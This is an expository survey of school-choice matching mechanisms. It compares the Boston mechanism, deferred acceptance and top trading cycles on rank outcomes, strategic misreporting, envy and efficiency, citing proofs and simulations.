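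Fewer students are placed after the first round because most applications go to schools that are already full. Some districts, such as Freiburg in Germany, avoid this by letting rejected students apply only to schools with places left. Under this version, fewer than 2 percent of students have no place after four rounds, compared with 16 percent under the standard version. But slightly fewer students get one of their top three choices (78 percent instead of 80), because some apply to their third or fourth choice earlier and take a place from a student who ranks that school higher.

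### Average rank

Every student without a place makes one application per round, so the average rank is the sum of the shares ω_1, ω_2, ω_3, …. Pritchard and Wilson proved that ω_k is between 1/(k + ln k) and 1/k for k ≥ 3. The sum of 1/k up to n is about ln n, which suggests that the average rank grows like ln n.

This is not a proof, because the recurrence describes a fixed round as the market grows, while the average also depends on rounds whose number grows with the market. A few students with very poor matches could change the average considerably. Pritchard and Wilson proved only that the average rank divided by n tends to zero. They conjectured from simulations that the average rank is of order log n, but smaller by a constant factor than under serial dictatorship, in which students choose in turn from the remaining schools.

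Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, showed that the conjecture has the correct order of growth but the wrong constant factor. For any priorities, the average rank divided by ln n tends to 1, as it does for serial dictatorship and deferred acceptance.

The upper bound is nH_n, the expected number of draws in the coupon collector problem, plus at most n more applications to complete the final round. For the lower bound, Ortega considers how long it takes until only about (ln n)² schools have never received an application.

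- If this takes at most 2n/ln n rounds, each student has tried only a small share of the schools by then. Ruling out repeat applications has therefore saved very little, and the total is close to the coupon collector's n ln n.
- If it takes longer, more than (ln n)² schools are vacant in each of those rounds, so at least that many students apply each time. This alone adds up to about 2n ln n applications.

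The theorem allows the average ranks under the two mechanisms to differ by an amount that is small relative to ln n, and at realistic market sizes this difference is noticeable. In Ortega's simulations with n = 10,000, the average rank was 8.44 under the Boston mechanism and 9.74 under deferred acceptance, a difference of 13 percent. If the gap stayed at 1.3 places, it would still be 9 percent in a market of a million.

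The Boston mechanism gives far more students their first choice but improves the average only a little, because it also leaves some students with very poor matches. The recurrence suggests that in a market of 1,000, nearly ten students still have no place after 99 rejections each.

*Trade-offs in School Choice* (Mennle and Seuken, 2014) compares the full distributions of ranks. One assignment "rank dominates" another if, for every k, it gives at least as many students one of their top k choices. In the example above, honest reporting under the Boston mechanism gives two students their first choice and one their third, which rank dominates an assignment with two second choices and one third. Student m3 is still worse off, so rank dominance does not mean that everyone benefits.

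Mennle and Seuken proved that if students report their preferences truthfully, the Boston mechanism does at least as well whenever the two mechanisms are comparable by rank dominance. They also simulated markets with ten schools, a common priority order and preference lists drawn uniformly at random, using 10,000 sets of lists for each market size. The mechanisms were comparable in 24 percent of cases in the smaller markets, but in only 8 percent with 1,000 students. In the other 92 percent, each mechanism gave more students one of their top k choices for some values of k, so a district's choice between them depends on how much it values giving students their first choice relative to keeping them out of schools they ranked low.

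### If students know all the lists

Under the Boston mechanism, many honest students could have gotten a school they prefer by misreporting. Suppose each school has its own random priority order and everyone is honest. In a large market, a student has a 37 percent chance of missing their first choice. Had they listed their second choice first, they would have had a 63 percent chance of beating everyone who applied there in the first round. Overall, 23 percent of students miss their first choice but would have gotten their second by listing it first. Since 11 percent of students get their second choice anyway, the other 12 percent could have gained by misreporting. Including students who could have gained by listing a lower choice first raises the total to 21 percent.

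This share does not shrink as the market grows, because a student can manipulate the Boston mechanism by applying earlier to a school that would then accept them. Under deferred acceptance, a large market protects against manipulation because rejection chains usually do not return to the participant who started them.

If students know all the lists and priorities, those who can gain will change their lists, and others will respond. Ergin and Sönmez proved that the Nash equilibrium outcomes of this game are exactly the stable matchings under students' true preferences.

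- Suppose an outcome is not stable. Then some student prefers a school that has a free place or has accepted someone with lower priority. If the student had listed that school first, it would have accepted them. They can therefore gain by changing their list, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.
- Suppose a matching is stable, and every student lists their school in that matching first. Everyone gets a place in the first round. Any school that a student would prefer is then full of students with higher priority who also listed it first, so no change of list can help.

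Dur, Mennle and Seuken (2018) extended the result to a wider class of mechanisms that give as many students as possible their stated first choice.

In the equilibrium built in the second part, every student gets their stated first choice, even if they truly rank that school low. Ergin and Sönmez therefore warn against judging the mechanism by official statistics. In 1991, for example, 74 percent of Boston's sixth graders got the school they listed first, but some may have listed it only because they expected to get in.

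In *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, Ortega (2025) combines this theorem with the known results for uniform lists, again with independent priorities at each school. Since no equilibrium gives a student a better school than deferred acceptance does, the share of students who get their true first choice is at most of order 1/log n in every equilibrium, compared with 63 percent when all students report truthfully.

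The average rank depends on which equilibrium students reach. It is of order log n in the students' best stable matching and n/log n in their worst. For n = 1,000, Ortega puts it at the 7th choice when students report honestly and the 145th in the worst equilibrium. The 145 comes from evaluating n/ln n at n = 1,000, and it is close to the 137 that Ashlagi and colleagues found when they simulated the same stable matching.

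The range is this wide only when there are exactly as many places as students. The average rank in every equilibrium is good if there is one extra place and poor if there is one too few.

The fall in the number of students who get their first choice also depends on the schools' priorities. If all schools rank students in the same order, as in Pritchard and Wilson's model, the only equilibrium outcome is the result of serial dictatorship, which gives half the students their first choice. A district that ranks all students by a single lottery would therefore lose much less from strategic behaviour than Ortega's result suggests.

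### If students know only how lists are drawn

Parents rarely know every other family's list. Pritchard and Wilson argue that if each student knows only that the others' lists are uniformly random, honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that no student can expect to gain by lying on their list.

Suppose everyone else reports their preferences honestly, and a student knows nothing that distinguishes one school from another. Let p_k be the probability that the student gets the school in kth place on the submitted list. By symmetry, p_k does not depend on which school that is. It also cannot increase with k. For example, if the student gets a school with one place by listing it fifth, nobody applied there in the first four rounds, so they would also have got it by listing it second. The student therefore does best by listing the schools in true order of preference, which gives the favourite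 the highest probability, the second choice the next highest, and so on. This holds however much more the student values one school than another.

Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, prove this for a market with five students and four places. An honest student has a 61 percent chance of getting their first choice under the Boston mechanism, compared with 33 percent under deferred acceptance with a separate lottery at each school.

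Under uniform random lists, the predicted share of students who get their first choice therefore depends on what students know. If they know only the distribution, they can all report honestly, and 63 percent get their first choice. The share tends to zero if they know every list and every school's separate priorities.

Students also lose their reason to be honest if they know their priority differs between schools. Suppose a student in a large uniform market has the lowest priority at their first choice and the highest at their second, perhaps because a sibling attends it. An honest list gives them only about a 60 percent chance of getting into one of the two, but listing their second choice first guarantees them a seat there.

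Unequal popularity has a similar effect, even if priorities are completely random. Suppose three students compete for two schools, A and B, with one place each. Each student independently prefers A with probability 80 percent, and a lottery decides priority. A student who prefers A and expects the other two to be honest has these chances:

| Submitted list | Gets A | Gets B | Gets no place |
|---|---|---|---|
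| A, B | 41.3% | 21.3% | 37.3% |
| B, A | 1.3% | 81.3% | 17.3% |

Lying lowers the student's chance of getting into A by 40 percentage points and raises their chance of getting into B by 60, so it helps if B is worth more than two-thirds as much to them as A. If the schools were equally popular, the student would get whichever school they listed first with probability 58.3 percent and the other with probability 8.3 percent, so honesty would always be best. The argument for honesty therefore fails in the popularity model that Immorlica and Mahdian used for deferred acceptance, unless all schools are equally popular.

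Featherstone and Niederle tested both kinds of market in a laboratory. When preferences were drawn uniformly at random, students usually reported them truthfully, and the rate of truthful reporting did not differ significantly between the two mechanisms. In the other market, all five students had the same preferences over three schools, and three had higher priority at every school. In equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, these three list the best school first and skip the middle one, while the other two list the middle school first.

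Seven groups played this game 15 times each, and none of the 105 rounds had all five students playing the equilibrium. The low-priority students quickly learned not to list the best school first. But in the last five rounds, the high-priority students still submitted honest lists about two-thirds of the time, although skipping the middle school was often the better choice. So students respond to incentives, but equilibrium may not predict their behaviour well even in a small, repeated game, and may do worse in a district with thousands of families who usually take part once.

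### Sincere and sophisticated students

The Boston mechanism may be unfair to honest families when others strategise. *Sincere and Sophisticated Players in the Boston Mechanism* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2007) studies a market with strict priorities that everyone knows, in which "sincere" students always report honestly and "sophisticated" students play a best response. The equilibrium outcomes are the stable matchings of a modified market, in which sincere students move down the priority order at every school they do not list first. In the equilibrium that is best for sophisticated students, they do at least as well as under deferred acceptance, and no student would do better by being sincere.

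Most districts have coarse priorities instead, with many students tied and a lottery to separate them. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) shows that this can reverse both conclusions. In one example, three students compete for one place at each of two schools, and all value the first school at 3 and the second at 2. If all are sophisticated, each lists the first school first with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 5/3. If the others know that one student is sincere and will always list the first school first, each of them does so with probability 0.6. The sincere student's expected payoff is then 9/5 and the others' is 8/5. Sincerity works here as a commitment that deters competitors, so it helps only if the others know about it. It would have no such effect under strict priorities, because a student with higher priority would still be admitted ahead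 of the sincere student.

Babaioff and colleagues then prove what they call "anything-goes" theorems for large uniform markets. All students have equal priority at every school, and everyone knows the others' preferences and who is sincere, but not the lottery results. Each student values only their top two schools. If the second is worth more than two-thirds of the first, and the market has both sincere and sophisticated students, then however large the market is, a fixed share of students would do better being sincere and another fixed share would do better being sophisticated. Similarly, a fixed share of each type prefers deferred acceptance to every equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, and a fixed share prefers the reverse.

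The second result comes from counting how often one small pattern of preferences occurs. Student z lists schools a and b, student y lists a and c, and student x lists b and d, while nobody else lists any of these schools. All three report their true preferences under the Boston mechanism. Student z gets a with probability 1/2 and otherwise gets nothing, because x has already taken b. Under deferred acceptance, z can still compete with x for b after losing a, and gets it with probability 1/4. Student z therefore prefers deferred acceptance, while x prefers the Boston mechanism because it guarantees x a place at b.

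The proof guarantees that at least about one student in 7,500 is in z's position, and at least the same share in x's. The true shares of winners and losers are probably much larger, since many other patterns have the same effect, but the theorem does not show which group is larger or how much the winners gain.

Field studies cited by Babaioff and colleagues have mixed results. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, researchers estimated that both sincere and sophisticated students gained from the Boston mechanism, and that sophisticated students gained more. A study of Amsterdam found that students would do better under deferred acceptance, and one of a Beijing neighbourhood found that sincere students gained relative to sophisticated ones. Earlier theoretical results in favour of the Boston mechanism assumed that schools had no priorities. Troyan (2012), in *Comparing school choice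 mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, showed that these results can fail when schools give some students priority over others. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that districts concerned mainly with fairness should usually still choose deferred acceptance, because sophisticated families can respond to competition fairly easily, while sincere families need a reputation for sincerity to benefit from it.

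## How often deferred acceptance and its rivals give poor or envied assignments

Families can safely report their true preferences under student-proposing deferred acceptance, but it can leave students with schools they would rather trade. As Reny (2022) explains in *Efficient Matching in the School Choice Problem*, Kesten (2010) showed in *School Choice with Consent* that for any set of schools and numbers of places, there are preferences and priorities for which deferred acceptance gives every student their worst or second-worst school. With three or more schools, every student then envies someone, meaning that they prefer that student's school to their own.

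Reny gives an example with five students (the m's) and five schools (the w's) with one place each. The rankings left out of the table do not matter.

| Student | Preferences | School | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w2, w1, w3 | w1 | m2, m1, m5, m4, m3 |
| m2 | w3, w1, w5 | w2 | m3, m5, m4, m1, m2 |
| m3 | w3, w4, w2 | w3 | m1, m5, m2, m3, m4 |
| m4 | w1, w2, w4 | w4 | m4, m3, m5 |
| m5 | w4, w1, w3, w2, w5 | w5 | any |

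Under deferred acceptance, m1, m3 and m4 get their third choices (w3, w2 and w4), m2 gets their second (w1) and m5 gets their last (w5). If m1 instead took w2, m2 took w3, m3 took w4 and m4 took w1, all four would be better off, three of them with their first choice, and m5 would be no worse off. This trade would not be stable, because m5 has higher priority at w1, w2 and w3 than the students who would move there. The deferred acceptance assignment is therefore not Pareto efficient, since a change could help some students without hurting others.

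Such examples prove only that inefficiency is possible. Random lists make it possible to measure how common it is.

### Students whom nobody envies

A student whom nobody envies has nothing to offer in a trade. Ortega and colleagues proved that with n students, n schools and uniform random lists, deferred acceptance leaves exactly H_n such students on average. The proof starts from the coupon collector argument, in which students draw schools at random, discarding repeats, until every school has been drawn.

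1. One student envies another exactly when they applied to the other's school and it rejected them. A student is therefore unenvied if nobody else ever applied to their school.
2. These are the schools that come up exactly once. If a student draws a school they have already tried, they are drawing again only because that school turned them down for someone else, so it has had at least two applicants.
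3. Take the school whose first appearance leaves j − 1 schools still to come. It comes up only once if all the other j − 1 appear before it does again. Each of these j schools is equally likely to be the last to appear, so the probability is 1/j.
4. Adding 1/j from j = 1 to n gives H_n.

Ortega and colleagues take the result of the last two steps from a 2006 article by Myers and Wilf. The formula is exact even for tiny markets. With two students, both are unenvied if their first choices differ, and only one is unenvied if their first choices are the same, so the average number of unenvied students is 1.5, or H_2.

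The earlier approximation for ranks implies that about n/H_n students get their first choice, and these students envy nobody. For two students the approximation gives 1.33, but the true average is 1.5.

### Serial dictatorship and top trading cycles

Ortega and colleagues compare these numbers with random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in a random order. The kth student's first choice is still free with probability (n − k + 1)/n, so on average (n + 1)/2 students get their first choice.

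| Students | Unenvied, both mechanisms | First choices, deferred acceptance (approximate) | First choices, serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 19 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 134 | 500.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1,022 | 5,000.5 |

(For 10,000 students the paper gives roughly 1,100 first choices under deferred acceptance, which is closer to n/ln n than to n/H_n.)

Serial dictatorship gives far more students their first choice, but the average number of unenvied students is again exactly H_n. Only students who pick later can envy the kth student. When the student in position ℓ picks, n − ℓ + 1 schools are left. That student envies the kth student if they prefer the kth student's school to all of these, which has probability 1/(n − ℓ + 2), so they feel no envy with probability (n − ℓ + 1)/(n − ℓ + 2). The product of these fractions over all later positions is 1/(n − k + 1), the probability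 that nobody envies the kth student. With four students, for example, the first is unenvied with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. Adding up over all k gives 1/n + ... + 1/2 + 1, or H_n.

Top trading cycles is another efficient mechanism. It is strategy-proof, and unlike serial dictatorship it uses the schools' priorities. Each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. At least one closed loop must form. Every student in a loop gets the school they point to, and the process repeats with the remaining students and schools.

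In Reny's example, m1 points to w2, which points to m3, who points to w3, which points back to m1. So m1 gets w2 and m3 gets w3, their first choices. Then m2 gets w1, m4 gets w4 and m5 gets w5. Nobody is worse off than under deferred acceptance, but m2 prefers w3 to w1 and has higher priority at w3 than m3 does. Deferred acceptance never produces this kind of envy, which is called justified envy.

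The average numbers of first choices and unenvied students under serial dictatorship also apply to top trading cycles if each student starts out owning a random school. If two students want the same school, its owner keeps it, and each is equally likely to be the owner, just as each is equally likely to pick first under serial dictatorship. Knuth, and separately Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, proved that the two mechanisms are equivalent for any number of students. The equivalence does not cover justified envy, which also depends on priorities.

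### How many students could do better

Students who are unenvied or have their first choice cannot gain from a trade, but many others might not be able to either. A companion paper, *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2024), studies "unimprovable" students, who cannot get a better school than under deferred acceptance unless someone else gets a worse one. The paper draws an arrow from each student to everyone that student envies. A student is improvable exactly when they are on a cycle of arrows, because everyone on a cycle can take the next student's school.

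With uniform lists and priorities, the share of unimprovable students tends to zero. The proof shows that one group, within which every student can reach every other by following arrows, contains almost everyone:

1. If no such group existed, one could find two large sets of students, each containing at least a share ε of the market, with no arrow from the first set to the second. Nobody in the first set would then have applied to any school held by the second.
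2. A random application misses those schools with probability at most 1 − ε. If the first set makes at least Ln applications, all of them miss with probability at most (1 − ε)^(Ln).
3. There are at most 4ⁿ ways to choose the first set and the schools. If L is large enough, (1 − ε)^(Ln) is so small that, with high probability, no such pair of sets exists.
4. The number of applications per student grows without limit, so any fixed L is eventually reached.

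To show that the group contains 80 percent of students, the last step of the argument uses L = 14 and requires all but 5 percent of students to make at least 280 applications each. Since the average number of applications is only about ln n, this takes a market of more than 10^2,000 students.

In simulations, improvable students are already the majority in small markets, and they include nearly everyone who doesn't get their first choice. Students who do get their first choice can't be improved, and their share falls slowly, roughly as 1/ln n, where n is the number of students. It is about 13 percent in a market of 1,000 students and drops below 5 percent only at around 270 million.

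Improving one student's assignment might prevent improving another's. The companion paper proves that this hardly matters in a large uniform market, where every efficient mechanism that leaves nobody worse off than deferred acceptance gives almost everyone a better assignment. The students left out of all trades have no cycle of envy among themselves, so one can order them in a line where nobody envies anyone further along. If there were many of them, the two halves of the line would be large sets with nobody in the first envying anyone in the second, which the proof has already ruled out.

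Small markets can behave differently. *The Trade-off Between Minimal Instability and Larger Improvements over Deferred Acceptance* (2025) describes a market of ten students in which deferred acceptance is inefficient, but each student is left out of at least one maximal improvement.

Reny notes that no strategy-proof mechanism can always select an efficient assignment that makes nobody worse off than deferred acceptance does. Such assignments also do not help some of the students who most need it, because a student whom deferred acceptance leaves unmatched or gives their last choice can do better only if someone else does worse.

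### Correlated lists and larger schools

The companion paper also tests the result when students agree about which schools are good. If schools fall into tiers, each tier has a large group of improvable students, because nobody in a higher tier envies anyone in a lower one. The theorem also holds for the popularity model with complete lists if no school is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another.

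Some simulations set a school's value to a student at α times a common value plus 1 − α times a private one. In these simulations, the group is larger when students' tastes agree moderately than when they are independent, because students compete more and fewer get their first choice. The group becomes negligible only when α exceeds 0.9.

Agreement among schools has the opposite effect. With α = 0.75 for priorities and independent student preferences, the largest group contains only about 18 percent of students in markets of up to 1,000. High-priority students get in quickly and have little reason to envy anyone below them. If all schools rank students identically, deferred acceptance is the same as serial dictatorship and therefore efficient. But when α = 0.75 for both priorities and student preferences, the largest group contains more than 98 percent of students by n = 700.

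The theorem extends to schools with any fixed number of places q, although convergence is slower when q is larger. Each student makes fewer applications, but each rejection gives the student q others to envy. Ortega finds that with m such schools, the average rank under both deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism grows like (ln m)/q. For 1,000 schools with ten places each, the formula gives 0.7, which is below the best possible rank of 1, so it is useful only for much larger markets.

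Direct counts from real districts are scarce. Students who get their first choice are unimprovable, so the companion paper collects data on how many do. The share ranges from 6–13 percent in Barbados to 73 percent in Boston, with New York City at 41 percent. These figures come from submitted lists, which may omit schools that students like but do not expect to get. In Budapest, 47 percent of students get the first choice on their submitted list, but only an estimated 11 percent get their true first choice.

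### What strategy-proofness costs in rank

*The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice* (Ortega and Klein, 2022) compares deferred acceptance and top trading cycles with a mechanism that ignores priorities and minimises the average rank students give their assigned schools. It also includes Kesten's efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which runs deferred acceptance and finds the last "interrupter", a student who displaces someone from a school and is later rejected by it. The mechanism removes that school from the interrupter's list and runs deferred acceptance again, repeating until no interrupters remain. Neither Kesten's mechanism nor rank minimisation is strategy-proof.

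Ortega and Klein simulated 1,000 markets with 100 students, 100 one-place schools, and uniform preferences and priorities, assuming that everyone reports honestly.

| Average over 1,000 markets | Rank-minimising | Efficiency-adjusted | Top trading cycles | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Worst rank | 6 | 16 | 64 | 23 |
| Students with first choice | 53% | 40% | 50% | 21% |
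| Students with justified envy | 30% | 13% | 37% | 0% |

As the market size n grows, the average rank under the two strategy-proof mechanisms grows like ln n, but the minimum possible average stays below 2. In a large market, the rank-minimising assignment gives half the students their first choice, a quarter their second, an eighth their third, and so on. The unluckiest student fares worst under top trading cycles, much like the last student to choose in a serial dictatorship, who gets a random leftover school.

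Rank minimisation also causes less justified envy than top trading cycles, even though it ignores priorities. A student assigned their ith choice prefers i − 1 other schools. At each of these, they have lower priority than the student assigned there with probability 1/2, so they have no justified envy with probability 1/2^(i−1). Averaging this over the rank distribution gives one-third of students with justified envy under rank minimisation. Under serial dictatorship, about 1/(i(i + 1)) of students get their ith choice, and the same calculation gives 2 ln 2 − 1, or 39 percent. Ortega and Klein use that figure for top trading cycles because Che and Tercieux proved that the share of students with justified envy is the same under both mechanisms in the limit.

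The same pattern appeared with ten schools of ten places each. In data on 10,131 students and 244 schools in Budapest in 2015, rank minimisation again did best and deferred acceptance worst. The differences were small on the lists students submitted, which contained only about four schools each. The average rank on those lists was 1.5 under rank minimisation, 1.9 under top trading cycles, 2.0 under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism and 2.1 under deferred acceptance. With estimated preferences over all 244 schools, the average was 2.7 under rank minimisation, 8.9 under top trading cycles, 4.4 under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism and 12.3 under deferred acceptance.

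If students would manipulate the alternatives, these figures overstate the disadvantage of strategy-proof mechanisms. Ortega and Klein tested this for rank minimisation by having up to 80 percent of the Budapest students with a reason to misreport follow one of two simple rules, such as moving their first choice to the bottom of the list. The average rank rose only from 1.48 to 1.56. But the rules were fixed and students did not respond to each other, so the test does not show what would happen in equilibrium.

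### When some schools are better than others

A better rank may be worth little. In a uniform market of 1,000 where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving from seventh choice to first gains a student about 0.006. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences*, find a similar contrast between extreme and typical cases for serial dictatorship. In the worst case, it achieves only a share of order 1/√n of the highest possible total utility. If values are independent draws between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the highest possible total is on average at most about 1/μ times the total under serial dictatorship, or twice that total for uniform values. This is because serial dictatorship does at least as well as a random assignment, which gives each student about μ, and no student can get more than 1.

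Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets*, therefore count only gains above some fixed amount ε. As in Lee's model, a student's utility depends on a common and a private value, but each school's priorities are independent and uniformly random. They call a mechanism asymptotically efficient if the share of students who could gain more than ε from a Pareto improvement tends to zero. They call it asymptotically stable if the share of student-school pairs in which the student and the school would each gain more than ε by blocking also tends to zero.

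If all schools have the same common value, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles meet both standards. Under deferred acceptance, even the unluckiest student gets a school they ranked about (ln n)² or better, which is near the top of a long list. This is consistent with the companion paper's finding that almost everyone is improvable, because most of those improvements are tiny in a large market.

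The result changes if there are two tiers and every student prefers any top school to any lower one. Suppose 1,000 students compete for 500 top schools and 500 lower ones, each with one place. Under deferred acceptance, students who end up in the lower tier have first applied to every top school. Each top school therefore has more than 500 applicants, and each application has at most about a 1 in 501 chance of success. About 90 percent of students or more are rejected by all of their 50 favourite schools. Since half of all students get a top school, at least four-fifths of those who do get one outside their 50 favourites. By the formula for unequal numbers, the average rank for students who get top schools is about 210 out of 500, only slightly better than if those schools were assigned at random. These students could trade among themselves and nearly all get schools close to the top of their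 lists, so the inefficiency remains large however big the market is.

Top trading cycles avoids this loss but leaves much justified envy. A student who gets a top school by trading has high priority at the school they give up, but not necessarily at the one they receive. Each student in the lower tier has about a one-half chance of outranking that student at the school they receive. The hard part of the proof is showing that such trades account for a share of the top places that doesn't vanish as the market grows, because students who take a school where they have the highest priority cause no justified envy.

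Che and Tercieux propose a compromise, deferred acceptance with a "circuit breaker". Students enter one at a time, and once any student has made κ applications, all current assignments become final and the remaining students start again with the remaining schools. The mechanism is serial dictatorship when κ = 1 and deferred acceptance when there is no limit. If κ is at least (ln n)² but small compared with n, the mechanism is asymptotically efficient and stable, because it tends to fill the top tier and then stop before the surplus students can push everyone there into schools they rank lower. It is not strategy-proof, because the student who triggers a stop can lose by having listed only popular schools. Few students are in that position, so truthful reporting is an approximate equilibrium in a large market.

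The mechanisms were tested on New York City's 2009–2010 high school match, in which about 80,000 students could each list up to 12 programs. In the version of the circuit breaker used there, a stage ends when a chosen number of students have each made κ applications.

| Lists used | Outcome | Deferred acceptance | Circuit breaker | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Improvable students | 5,190 | 2,410 | 0 |
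| Submitted | Students with justified envy | 0 | 4,620 | 18,943 |
| Estimated, complete | Improvable students | 29,293 | 18,383 | 0 |
| Estimated, complete | Students with justified envy | 0 | 704 | 21,029 |

(The circuit breaker uses κ = 4 and 2,000 students for the submitted lists, and κ = 8 and 3,000 students for the estimated ones.)

The submitted lists leave out some programs students would accept, while the estimated lists include programs they might refuse. Che and Tercieux therefore treat the two sets of results as lower and upper bounds on the conflict between efficiency and stability. Between about 6 and 37 percent of students could do better than under deferred acceptance without hurting anyone, compared with nearly everyone in a very large uniform market.

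## What a low frequency of manipulable cases does and does not guarantee

A district that uses student-proposing deferred acceptance can tell every student that they cannot gain by lying about their preferences. A theorem that few participants can gain by lying supports only the weaker claim that most of them cannot. The table compares the two guarantees, using "profile" to mean a full set of preference lists, one for each participant.

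| | Strategy-proofness | Typical average-case theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Every profile | Most profiles drawn from one distribution |
| Participants | Everyone | All but a small share |
| Other people's reports | Anything | Their true lists |
| Market size | Any | Large enough |

Manipulation can still be common under each of the weaker conditions. If applicants list two programs at random, at most about 24 programs can gain from manipulation on average, however large the market. But suppose that hospitals come in neighbouring pairs and that each has one former student among the applicants. Every former student ranks their own hospital first and its neighbour second, while every hospital prefers its neighbour's student to its own. When applicants propose, each student is matched to their own hospital, and every hospital could gain by listing only its neighbour's student.

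A low average also does not guarantee that every participant will rarely gain by lying. A program that a third of all applicants rank first can keep its incentive to lie as the market grows. Even if only 20 of 20,000 programs can gain, the low frequency is not very reassuring when everyone can guess which 20 they are.

Other participants' mistakes can also create an incentive to lie. Suppose applicant m1 prefers program w1, applicant m2 prefers program w2, and both programs prefer m2. Both applicants get their first choice in the only stable matching, so w1 cannot gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Now suppose w2 submits its two names in the wrong order by mistake. If w1 lists only m2, then m1 moves on to w2 and displaces m2, who proposes to w1. Because of w2's mistake, w1 gets the applicant it prefers by lying, whereas honesty would have left it with m1.

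A limit theorem may give no useful bound for a market of realistic size. With lists of length 15, the proved bound is larger than the number of programs unless there are millions of programs.

### What sampling can miss

Simulations can estimate how often a mechanism is manipulable, but they cannot show that it never is. With ten participants on each side and complete lists, there are (10!)^20 preference profiles, or about 10¹³¹. Suppose someone tests a mechanism on 1,000 of these, drawn uniformly at random, and finds none in which anyone can gain by misreporting preferences. If a share p of all profiles were manipulable, the probability of missing them all would be (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the share is therefore about 0.3 percent, so more than 10¹²⁸ profiles could still be manipulable. Even if 10¹⁸ draws turned up no manipulable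 profile, the same bound would allow more than 10¹¹³ of them.

Checking every preference profile is possible only for very small markets. Mennle and Seuken's *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) gives exact values for how far one assignment mechanism falls short of strategy-proofness, but calculating them requires checking a large share of all profiles. With 16 participants and four kinds of object, there are more than 10²² profiles.

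The worst profiles also tend to have a structure that random lists almost never have. Suppose ten applicants all have different first choices, and each program ranks last the applicant who ranks it first. When applicants propose, every program gets its last choice. When programs propose, at most one program gets its last choice, because a program proposes to that applicant only after the other nine have rejected it, and that proposal ends the procedure. At least nine of the ten programs could therefore gain by truncating their lists when applicants propose. Uniform sampling produces this pattern about once in 28 trillion draws.

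The most extreme known markets have a similar structure. Irving and Leather published a family of them in 1986, and the version with four participants on each side looks like this:

| Applicant | Preferences | Program | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w1 | m4, m3, m2, m1 |
| m2 | w2, w1, w4, w3 | w2 | m3, m4, m1, m2 |
| m3 | w3, w4, w1, w2 | w3 | m2, m1, m4, m3 |
| m4 | w4, w3, w2, w1 | w4 | m1, m2, m3, m4 |

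The two sides' tastes are exactly opposed, so an applicant's first choice ranks that applicant last, their second choice ranks them third, and so on. Giving every applicant their first choice is stable, and so is giving everyone their second, third or fourth. Six more stable matchings give some applicants their choice at one rank and the rest their choice at the next rank down, for a total of ten.

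Irving and Leather double a market by adding a second copy of it. Applicants rank the programs in their own copy first and then those in the other copy, in the same pattern, while programs rank the applicants in the other copy first. Repeated doubling gives 268 stable matchings with eight participants on each side and 195,472 with sixteen, and the number grows roughly like 2.28^n, where n is the number of participants on each side. A market with sixteen on each side made up of separate two-by-two markets would have only 256. In Irving and Leather's markets, everyone on one side is a stable partner of everyone on the other, so every program could move from its last choice to its first.

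With 100 participants on each side, uniform sampling practically never produces a market with 2⁵⁰ or more stable matchings, because the average number is about 169. If a share p of markets had that many, they alone would add at least p × 2⁵⁰ to the average, so p can be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, and a trillion random markets would probably include none.

### Honesty under every distribution

An average-case result is stronger if it holds for many distributions. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2017) consider a participant who knows the distribution from which the others' reports are independently drawn, but not the reports themselves. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every distribution that gives each possible report positive probability and every ε > 0, no participant in a large enough market can expect to gain more than ε by lying.

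This is stronger than a result for uniform lists because it allows some schools or programs to be much more popular than others. It also doesn't require other participants to report honestly, or participants to know the distribution. If they think that any of several distributions might be the right one, honesty is still nearly optimal in a large enough market.

The condition is weaker than strategy-proofness because someone who knew every submitted list might still gain a lot. The market size at which honesty becomes nearly optimal can also differ between distributions, so there may be no single size that works for all of them.

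Azevedo and Budish use an auction to show why every possible report must have some probability. Suppose an auctioneer sells two units per bidder at a single price, and all bidders but one are certain to ask for two units at $100 each. If the remaining bidder asks for only one unit, there is a surplus and the price falls from $100 to $0. This happens however many bidders there are, much as one extra program changes the outcome in a balanced matching market. If reports vary enough, a single bidder is very unlikely to have this effect.

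Deferred acceptance meets the condition, including for the side that receives proposals. In the model, participants belong to a fixed number of groups and care only about which group their partner comes from, and a lottery breaks ties within groups. The proof uses the fact that no program envies another program in its group with a worse lottery number. If one program preferred the other's applicant to its own, that applicant would also prefer the first program, because of its better lottery number, and the two would block the matching.

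A program that lies is treated like a program in its group that truly has the false list, and its lie slightly changes the overall distribution of reports. The lack of envy rules out any gain from the different treatment, apart from luck in the lottery, which averages out in a large market. The effect on the distribution also vanishes as the market grows. The proved bound on the total gain shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many participants.

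The fixed number of groups is a strong assumption. It means that every program gains more equivalents as the market grows, so no single program can stay uniquely popular. Azevedo and Budish themselves call the finite number of types "an important limitation in matching models".

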